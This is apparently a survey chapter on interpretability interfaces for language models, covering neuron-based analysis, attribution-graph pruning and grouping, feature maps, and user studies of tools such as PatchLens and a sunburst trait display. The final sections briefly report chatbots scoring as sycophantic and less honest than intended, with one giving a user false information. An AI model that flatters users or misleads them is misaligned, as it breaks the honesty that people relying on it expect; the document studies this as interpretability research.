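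Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a user could still interpret them.

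Neurons make it easier to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning leaves the neurons in place, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares them one by one, without training a crosscoder. In the same study, using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods.

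Neurons have two of the three properties that Leask and colleagues looked for by construction. They are unique, since everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons, and they are complete for the MLP block, because its output is the sum of their contributions (plus a constant in some models). Sparse autoencoders guarantee neither property. Researchers disagree about whether neurons have the third property, atomicity, and whether there are too many neurons to look at.

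### How many neurons a display would need

Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert neurons available to each token in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a display could leave most neurons out.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models get larger, they need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number:

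| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token, over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons grew 36-fold. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Even in the model they used, including that expert in the count raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

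The reply also questions how much of the selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons seemed selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This result may not apply to the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

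No one can examine 286,000 neurons for a single token. Sparse autoencoders have only 35 to 40 active features per token in the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries, but these features cover one layer of a small model and leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The two counts aren't fairly comparable because they don't hold the loss in accuracy constant.

Explaining one answer also takes far fewer units than the whole model uses. A neuron may help the model get grammar or punctuation right without affecting whether it answers "Austin". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits by attribution. If this holds for larger models, the number of active neurons is a weaker reason to use learned features than it seems, at least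 in a display that ranks units by their influence on one output.

Other researchers doubt that the return to neurons changes much. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda considered the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This may be the most serious gap, because a neuron with a clear label can still contribute to something that no single label describes. The team behind the reply plans to test the 90% figure in its own labelling study.

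### Different units for different parts

The argument for neurons covers only MLP blocks, and the residual stream has no neurons. In Gemma 2 2B the stream consists of 2,304 numbers, each a sum of what every earlier component has written, and there is little reason to expect any single number to mean something. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the stream but not in the MLP neurons of a well-trained model, because the stream has much more need to compress information and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a designer would show neurons for the MLP blocks and learned features for the stream between them.

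In Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects a similar division. Balsam considers MLP blocks already fairly sparse and tractable, and expects attention to need a third kind of unit, found by taking apart the model's parameters. The interview describes units in the residual stream as spaces of a few dimensions instead of single directions. In a vision model, one such unit represents rabbits, with the ears in one part of the space and the face in another.

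A sparse autoencoder would probably split that space into several rabbit features, and a larger dictionary would split it further. If the whole space were one unit, the user would see a single entry for rabbits. The display would then need a small map marking the current input's position, because a bar showing how active the unit is would not show whether the network had detected the ears or the face.

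## Filtering, grouping and simplifying what is shown

Even when units are well chosen, there are too many to display. A cross-layer transcoder has around a hundred active features at each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of influences among them. Designers have to reduce this by leaving units out, merging them, averaging over inputs or reducing many dimensions to two. Each method removes different information, and viewers often can't tell from the display what is missing.

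### Ranking and cutting

The simplest operation is to sort units by a score and show the top of the list. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) does this to find features that are associated with a classifier's mistakes. Its tool, SAEfarer, ranks the 6,144 features of an autoencoder trained on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. A user can find, for example, the features with the largest share of articles that the model labelled "business" when the correct label was "science and technology".

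A ranking by percentage can favour rare features. A feature active in three articles, all misclassified, would rank above one active in a thousand articles, 400 of them misclassified. SAEfarer's table also shows how often each feature is active, so a user can spot such cases.

The tool shortens the examples too, showing only the most active token and a few words around it. Five PhD students tried it in a pilot study. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model or the official label was wrong. Most also wanted to see all the features active on one text, which a ranked list of separate features can't show.

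### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph shows the active features of one prompt together with their influences on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the graph of the Dallas prompt:

1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of non-trivial prompts.
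2. Correct the replacement for the prompt being studied. The software adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had in the original model. The outputs now match exactly.
3. Compute the direct effect of each node on each later one.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least.
5. Group the remaining nodes by hand.

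The formula for the third step is

edge from s to t = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. Their product is activation times gradient again. The formula is exact because the second step froze everything non-linear between the features, so the edges entering a feature add up to its total input. This holds only for the corrected replacement model. Even if its output matches the original model's on a prompt, the original may have reached that output in a different way.

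Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the circuit-tracing software. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this library, which works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

Its interface has four panes, which show the whole graph, the selected node's strongest inputs and outputs, that node's top examples, and the nodes the user has pinned. Long prompts are still a problem. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens and made graphs of more than 16 tokens scrollable to reduce clutter (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

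### Pruning by indirect influence

A node's direct effect on the output is a poor guide to its importance, because "Dallas" may act mostly by way of "Texas". The pruning algorithm therefore counts paths of every length:

1. Drop the signs of all edges. Then divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that every node's inputs total 1. Write the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
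2. Add up all the paths. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A² contains the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on:

   B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and B gives the total influence of every node on every other.
3. Use B to find each node's influence on the outputs, weighted by the outputs' probabilities.
4. Sort the nodes by influence, and keep the highest-ranked ones while their running total stays within 80% of the sum.
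5. Repeat the calculation on the smaller graph. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges until they cover 98% of the total score.

Suppose a graph has only five nodes: the token "Dallas", a feature for Texas, a feature for big cities, an error node and the output "Austin". Their direct effects are:

| Effect on | From Dallas | From Texas | From big cities | From error |
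|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cities | +3 | – | – | – |
| Texas | +8 | – | – | +2 |
| Austin | +2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

After the first step, the big-cities feature gets all its input from Dallas. Texas gets 0.8 from Dallas and 0.2 from the error node. Austin gets 0.2 from Dallas, 0.5 from Texas, 0.1 from big cities and 0.2 from the error node. Adding up the paths to Austin gives:

- Dallas: 0.2 directly, 0.8 × 0.5 through Texas and 1 × 0.1 through big cities, which makes 0.7
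- Texas: 0.5
- Error node: 0.2 directly and 0.2 × 0.5 through Texas, which makes 0.3
- Big cities: 0.1

Dallas and Texas together account for 75% of the sum of 1.6, and adding the error node would raise that to 94%, so the algorithm keeps only Dallas, Texas and the output. If nodes were ranked by direct effect alone, Texas would come first and Dallas would tie with the error node. The last step keeps all three remaining edges because even the weakest, from Dallas directly to Austin, has about 17% of the total score.

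The result is a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but 30% of the influence on Austin began in the error node, which is no longer shown. Ameisen and colleagues track this loss with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from errors. In the example, it is 0.7 before pruning. The completeness score is more lenient, giving partial credit for each important node whose inputs the features explain. After pruning, both scores count the removed nodes as errors. An interface could display them beside the graph so that the pruned version doesn't look more complete than it is.

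### How much to cut

With the default thresholds, pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. The share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. They compared four node thresholds on a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
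|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and loses little, while each later step loses more and removes fewer nodes. No threshold is obviously best, which is a good reason to let users adjust it, as circuit-tracer does.

Ranking by influence has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edges and then activation. For pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is high enough to help choose which features to inspect, but any single edge could still be misleading.

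Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore pruned theirs further, after tagging key nodes so that the algorithm would keep them. The smaller graphs are easier to explore, but the researchers' judgment of which nodes matter had shaped them before grouping began.

### What was missing before pruning

Some information is lost before the graph is simplified. An error node has outputs but no inputs, so a user who traces a path back to one can go no further. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues merge the error nodes at each token into one, which saves space but hides which layers the errors came from.

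Freezing the attention patterns removes another part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that it followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question similarly shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature marking B as correct, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

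The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To find such features, researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focused on features that were active in at least one of the two.

These gaps probably explain much of why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph did provide insight, a trained user could often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

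### Grouping by hand

Many nodes in a pruned graph have nearly the same role. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge the three into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters here.

The edges between supernodes are weighted averages. For each member of the target group, the software adds up the share of input that comes from the source group. It then averages over the members, giving less weight to those that get most of their input from inside their own group. Suppose one Texas feature gets 80% of its input from Dallas features and none from its own group, while a second gets 20% from Dallas and 75% from the first. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the edge from Dallas to Texas is

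(1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.68

A plain average would give 0.5, and would understate Dallas's role because the second feature mostly repeats the first.

No fixed rule determines which features belong in a group. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar outputs or similar edges, depending on "the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They call grouping somewhat subjective, and none of the automatic clustering methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

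An analyst's hypothesis can easily influence the diagram this way. Someone who suspects that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step will look for Texas features, and may include one that mostly concerns the state's laws. That seems reasonable for the Dallas prompt. The "Michael Jordan" group in a graph about basketball is more doubtful, because it includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The simplified diagram puts this feature inside a box labelled "Michael Jordan", so a reader has no reason to suspect it.

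The diagrams also leave out features the researchers find boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. The model's behaviour depends on these features, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of it the hand-made diagrams explain.

Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. The researchers initially mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because of what followed the feature's activations in the example texts. They could correct the label because they could plot every two-digit addition problem. The same check isn't possible for a feature for refusals, because nobody can list every text that might activate it.

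### Steering a group to test it

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so the results could not influence the grouping. They then set the activations of a whole group to a negative multiple of their original values and observed how the rest of the model changed. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas group. This fits the diagram, in which the state and the request for a capital follow separate paths until they combine.

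Neuronpedia lets users run such tests from the graph. In Lin's example on the Dallas prompt, suppressing the Texas group made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing the "capital" group made it answer "Texas". Lin calls these results strong evidence, but not proof.

Some results that seem to confirm the graph are weak evidence for it. The experiments keep the attention patterns frozen, so a direct effect that the graph shows between two features is almost certain to appear when someone steers the first. If the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, the informative results of steering A are the effects on C and the word. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output for this reason.

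The tests are lenient in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues often tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also adjusted the strength of the interventions. Suppressing the feature that promotes an "A" in the acronym did little at −1 times its normal activation, but had an effect at −5 times.

Steering a group tests only the group as a whole, so a successful test doesn't show that every member belongs. The "Michael Jordan" group, for example, would probably pass with or without its "synergy" feature. Steering the members one at a time would help, and so would steering a random group of equally influential features for comparison. Replacing the group with another one is a stricter test of its label. If the Texas group merely stood for "somewhere in the South", replacing it with California features would be less likely to produce "Sacramento".

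### Groups made by software

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to group the features in a graph. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges groups that mean the same thing. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of Gemma 2 2B costs about five cents, and annotating a dense one costs about 60 cents.

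They compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for the human ones and 22% for random ones. This test favours the automatic method because both use the same kind of description, whereas a person may group features by their role in the prompt. When the language model had to identify texts that activate a group, it scored 82% for both the human and automatic groups.

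On 100 questions like the Dallas prompt, the method produced a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. But GPT-5 mini is given the prompt when it does the grouping, and its training presumably covered the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so its groups could reflect the same expectations a human analyst would have. Steering partly addresses this concern, because suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the steps that earlier work had found.

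When grouping takes little effort, it becomes possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had a second model pick ten for review, of which they found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text mentioned no water. The model then continued with "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues read this as a sign of planning, but it could also be a simpler association, since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river.

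*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do instead of by how a model describes them. It records which input tokens drove each neuron in a graph and which output tokens the neuron promoted, over many prompts, then groups neurons with similar records. By the paper's criteria, members of a group should play similar roles and not push the output in opposite directions, and no single group should contain most of the graph. With 16 groups, the method put almost no opposed pairs together (0.1%), compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

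Labels for the groups were scored by how well a model could use them to predict the recorded effects. Human and automatic labels did about equally well for the inputs, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77, but the automatic labels did better for the outputs, with 0.81 against 0.65. An analyst still has to choose the number of groups. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a related method that varies one concept at a time across prompts and groups the features that react alike. Its reduced graphs for two prompts about capital cities had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

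### One input or many

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. It may show that a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through Texas, but not whether the model treats other cities this way. In 2019, image classifier researchers faced the same problem and tried two ways of summarising many inputs.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compare looking at single images to inspecting one tree when you want a map of the forest. To build an atlas of a GoogLeNet layer, they took a million photographs and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP, a method for reducing many dimensions to a few, to arrange these vectors on a plane with similar ones close together. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. The result is a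 grid of small images that change gradually from one to the next, for example from fur to legs or from sand to water.

In the atlas, a region of activations that supported "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and gums. A single photograph would be unlikely to reveal this confusion. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the intended class about 40% of the time.

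If a grid cell is too large, averaging can blend different activations and hide an important one. The atlas also covers only what appears in the sampled photographs, and it shows common combinations of channels but not which channels are in them. The layouts of two layers are unrelated, so a user can't follow a region of the map from one layer to the next.

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) keeps the channels and the links between them, and summarises each class of images. For every photograph, it lists the most active channels in each layer and, for each channel, the five channels in the previous layer that contribute most to it. It then counts how often each channel and link appears across the class, and uses PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages, to select the most important part of the resulting network. Like the pruning of attribution graphs, PageRank scores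 a node by its connections through the whole network.

For the tench, a fish, the summary included a channel for hands holding a fish, presumably because many of the photographs show anglers with their catch. This is useful to know, but the counts don't show that hands raise the score for "tench". Covering the hands in some of the photographs would test that. The counts also don't record which channels were active together. If half the photographs showed hands and the other half showed scales up close, the summary would include channels for both, even if no single photograph activated both.

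For language models, Ameisen and colleagues tried to replace the edges of single prompts with global weights, which come from the features' writing and reading vectors and don't depend on any text. Many of the largest weights made no sense. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection on paper even if no text ever activates both. They therefore multiplied each weight V by a measure of how often the features are active together:

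adjusted weight = V(i→j) × E[a(i) · a(j)] ÷ E[a(j)]

Here a(i) and a(j) are the activations of the two features, and E averages over many texts. With this weighting, the strongest connections became much easier to interpret. But if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. It therefore hides the kind of suppression that keeps Haiku's "can't answer" features inactive for familiar names.

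A user who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs a display of the input that produced it. Summaries across many inputs are better for finding patterns in the model's behavior that nobody thought to look for, and a single case can then show whether a pattern matters.

### Distances on a flat map

Recent tools apply the same kind of projection to the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature becomes a dot, and nearby dots should represent similar features. Similar usually means that the feature vectors point in similar directions in the full space. Two similar features may still be active on different texts, and neither may influence the other. They could also be two parts of one concept that a large dictionary has split.

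A flat map can't preserve even this limited meaning. The 2,304 perpendicular directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream are all equally far apart, but no more than three points on a plane can be. Any map of a few hundred unrelated features must therefore place some closer together than others, even though they are equally far apart in the model.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that UMAP can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. In one of their examples, two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space, but the map distorts how close they are. A tight cluster on such a map is worth inspecting, but the gaps between clusters mean much less, and the map can change with UMAP's settings.

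The tool SAE Semantic Explorer adds a second view that avoids some of these distortions. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the full space, shrinking the balls until each holds no more than a set number of features (five by default). Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and an edge connects two nodes if their balls share at least one feature. For example, one node on the border between food and animals contains features for sugar, honey and bees. The length of an edge on the screen has no definite meaning, however, and the graph still depends on the size of the balls.

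The UMAP maps and the ball graph can give different impressions of the same model. On the UMAP maps, features for everyday concepts form a dense cloud in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, split into two large clusters in the middle layers, and merge again later. The ball graph shows many smaller clusters in the middle layers. Someone who saw only the UMAP maps might conclude that the model sorts its concepts into two broad kinds.

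Paths across a map can also mislead. Yan and colleagues traced a chain of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics. Each step joins features that are close in the full space, but many small steps can connect features that have little in common. Carter and colleagues also drew paths on their atlas, such as one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, and warned that a smooth path on the plane may not be smooth in the original space.

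SAE Semantic Explorer also reduces clutter by leaving most features out. Gemma's dictionaries have about 65,000 features per layer, and the tool displays only those whose automatic labels resemble words from a chosen list, such as a set of 1,448 everyday concepts. This makes the map readable, but a feature with a poor label may be missing or appear under the wrong concept. For instance, a search for "fox" consistently finds features labelled as Fox News, but their nearest neighbour is "wolf", so the label may describe only part of what they represent.

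When a user clicks on a feature, the tool highlights its three nearest features. If an interface finds these neighbours in the full space, the user can see the map's distortion, because some of the highlighted dots will be on the far side of the map.

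## How people use these interfaces: studies of novices and experts

Unlike most chatbot users, the people who design interpretability tools usually know what a residual stream is and can read a grid of layers and tokens at a glance. Researchers have tested a few of these tools on people who didn't design them, but the results are hard to compare because some trials measured whether people liked a tool or felt confident, while others measured whether they could predict a model's behaviour or complete a task.

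### From a heatmap to a grid of words

PatchLens, the browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching, grew out of a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students. Lincroft and colleagues gave them a programming notebook that ran the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B and drew the results as a heatmap. Ten said they were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the plot with the model.

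Nine of the ten students who finished still saw hints of interesting behaviour in their own prompts. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly before "co", presumably the start of "copilot", became the top prediction. But this student didn't know how to generalise from one prompt to the model as a whole. Another generated too many graphs to look at. Several wanted to test whether the model used what the lens displayed, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

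The students were also confused that the model predicts a next token at every position, not only at the end of the prompt. They had not encountered this before, because a chatbot shows only its finished reply. Explaining it took up much of the session.

PatchLens replaces the heatmap with a grid of readable tokens, joined by arrows that trace the residual stream from layer to layer. Clicking a cell shows its ten highest-ranked tokens and dims most of the cells that could not have influenced it. To patch, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another's, and the software inserts that cell's vector. A third grid shows the altered run, with colours marking the inserted vector and the cells it changed.

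Ten other philosophy students spent two hours with the first complete version. The nine who filled in a standard usability questionnaire gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the benchmark for acceptable usability. The students needed outside help to navigate the tool, so the team built that help into it. Two students found the screen crowded, but the team kept it dense because users need to see many layers at once to follow a prediction across them.

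### A trial with 61 beginners

Lincroft and colleagues then recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens, with a guided tutorial, and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive guide that runs the small model GPT-2 and explains the parts of a transformer. Afterwards, everyone answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

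PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. It includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that either tool taught more. But a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, while the result is consistent with a considerable one for Transformer Explainer.

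Some of the gap may come from one test question, whose four answers all mentioned the model's "weights", a term the PatchLens tutorial never used. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of twelve. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Nobody took the test before using a tool, so the scores can't be used to measure how much either group learned.

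The groups differed much more in what they did. Of the 32 people using PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78. One of the 29 people using Transformer Explainer did so, and wrote a single prompt. Nearly all the other prompts that Transformer Explainer users ran were extensions of its default sentence.

Participants mostly kept the form of a tutorial prompt and changed its content. The tutorial has a prompt that begins "Earlier I told you my favorite color", which shows that the model can use only what the prompt contains. One participant asked instead about a favourite kind of pet, and then about a mother's name supposedly given the day before. Another moved from arithmetic to language with a pattern that contradicts the facts, and tried "Cats are made up of small mice."

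PatchLens users also reported less mental demand than the other group, with a median of 7 against 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The groups did not clearly differ on the other three ratings, which were usability, engagement and how easy the explanations were to follow. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, and both it and Transformer Explainer scored below the benchmark.

In their written comments, the two groups complained about different things:

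| Difficulty mentioned | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating or navigating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |
| Explicit confusion | 7% | 34% |

One PatchLens user spent a long time trying to drag cells and doubted that it had ever worked. A Transformer Explainer user found the technical terms hard to grasp and the graphic too complex. About a fifth of PatchLens users described an initial struggle that eased with practice, compared with 3% of Transformer Explainer users. These percentages are rough because the comments were short and the two people who classified them often disagreed at first, but they suggest that readable tokens removed one obstacle and the controls introduced another.

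### Engagement is not learning

The gap between 21 and one is better evidence that PatchLens users were more active than that they understood more. Even the evidence of greater activity needs some qualification, because PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen. Each unit of the PatchLens tutorial also suggested that users try a prompt of their own, so the tutorial may explain the gap as much as the grid does. When asked directly how engaging the material was, the two groups gave similar answers.

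Writing prompts could well help people learn, but the test didn't detect a benefit. It covered general facts about language models, such as whether confidence means an answer is correct. Participants didn't have to interpret a new grid or decide what to conclude from a patch, the skills PatchLens exercises most directly. PatchLens users might do better in a trial that tested those skills, though it would need a fair comparison group.

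Participants' ratings of their own understanding ranked the two tools in the opposite order from their accuracy. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5, slightly above the 3.30 of Transformer Explainer users, but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). When converted to the same scale, self-ratings were higher than accuracy on six of nine topics for PatchLens and on only one for Transformer Explainer. The conversion is somewhat arbitrary, since a rating of 3 doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the questions right.

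### Showing a chatbot's traits to the person who designs it

PatchLens users set out to learn how a model works. People who create a custom chatbot usually just want to know how it will behave. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for them that predicts a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the instructions that set up its behaviour before a conversation starts. For each trait, such as empathy, the method works like this:

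1. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one asking for empathy and the other for its opposite, along with questions that give a chatbot a chance to show either.
2. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The software averages the model's activations over the empathetic answers and over the unempathetic ones. The difference between the two averages is a vector v for empathy.
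4. When a user writes a new system prompt, the software takes the activation a at its last token and measures how far it points along v:

   score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖

The software rescales the scores to a range of −1 to 1 and displays them as a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). The outer ring has a wedge for each trait, which extends further the higher the score. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description, a percentage and the opposite trait. Karny and colleagues hoped that users would recognise a chatbot's personality from the overall shape before reading any values.

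Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half could see the sunburst chart. Before anyone saw it, all eighty predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each of fifteen traits. Their predictions differed systematically from the scores on eleven of them. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

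Some of these errors may be in the scores rather than in people's predictions. Karny and colleagues tested the scoring method on system prompts written to express a trait at five strengths. The intended strength explained 73 to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but a little over half for sycophancy and only about a third for hallucination. They also acknowledge that the coarse rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

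People liked the display, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. But they revised their prompts no more often than the control group, built chatbots with similar traits, and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. Participants were not asked to predict the traits again after the chat, so the study measured only their confidence in predicting, not whether the display made their predictions more accurate.

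Trust was higher with the display, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13, but the change in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups, which weakens the result. Higher trust is also not clearly desirable here, because the scores suggested that the chatbots were more sycophantic and less honest than their designers expected.

The sunburst display gave one participant a useful warning. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw from the display that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information from it. Karny and colleagues point out that an emotional-support chatbot is fairly easy to design, so most participants may have had little to fix.

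### A display that follows the conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can change as a conversation goes on, which a chart based on the system prompt can't show. The interface in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) therefore updates the sunburst after every message. Below it, a second panel plots one trait over the whole conversation, with a dot for each turn. The software switches this panel to the trait that has just changed most and adds a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" to the chat. Clicking an earlier dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls to the message that preceded it.

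The study had 246 participants and, unlike the first one, asked for trait ratings both before and after the chat. Everyone completed one session without a display. In a second session, 81 people again had no display, 85 had a fixed sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 had the updating version. They rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the scores from its activations:

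error = √(Σ (rating − score)² ÷ 6)

Ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the six traits. Someone who was off by 0.6 on every trait would have an error of 0.6. People without a display had errors of about this size, and talking to the chatbot didn't reduce them. Their average error rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for a standard assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a chatbot told to be bold and play any role.

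In the second session, people with either display judged the chatbot's average behaviour more accurately than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. People with the updating display were more accurate than people with the fixed one by a similar amount (0.32), but only when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the conversation rather than the first or last score.

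The displays also affected confidence. The control group, who never saw a display, made the least accurate judgements, yet they became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted it more. People who saw a display showed no such increase.

The study's main weakness is that it grades participants against the same quantity the display shows. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't copy an answer from the screen because they had to judge a whole conversation. But a person who remembered roughly how long each wedge had been could do well without understanding the chatbot any better. The results show that ordinary users can read these displays and combine what they see over ten minutes. Whether they learn how the chatbot behaves depends on whether the displayed scores describe its behaviour.

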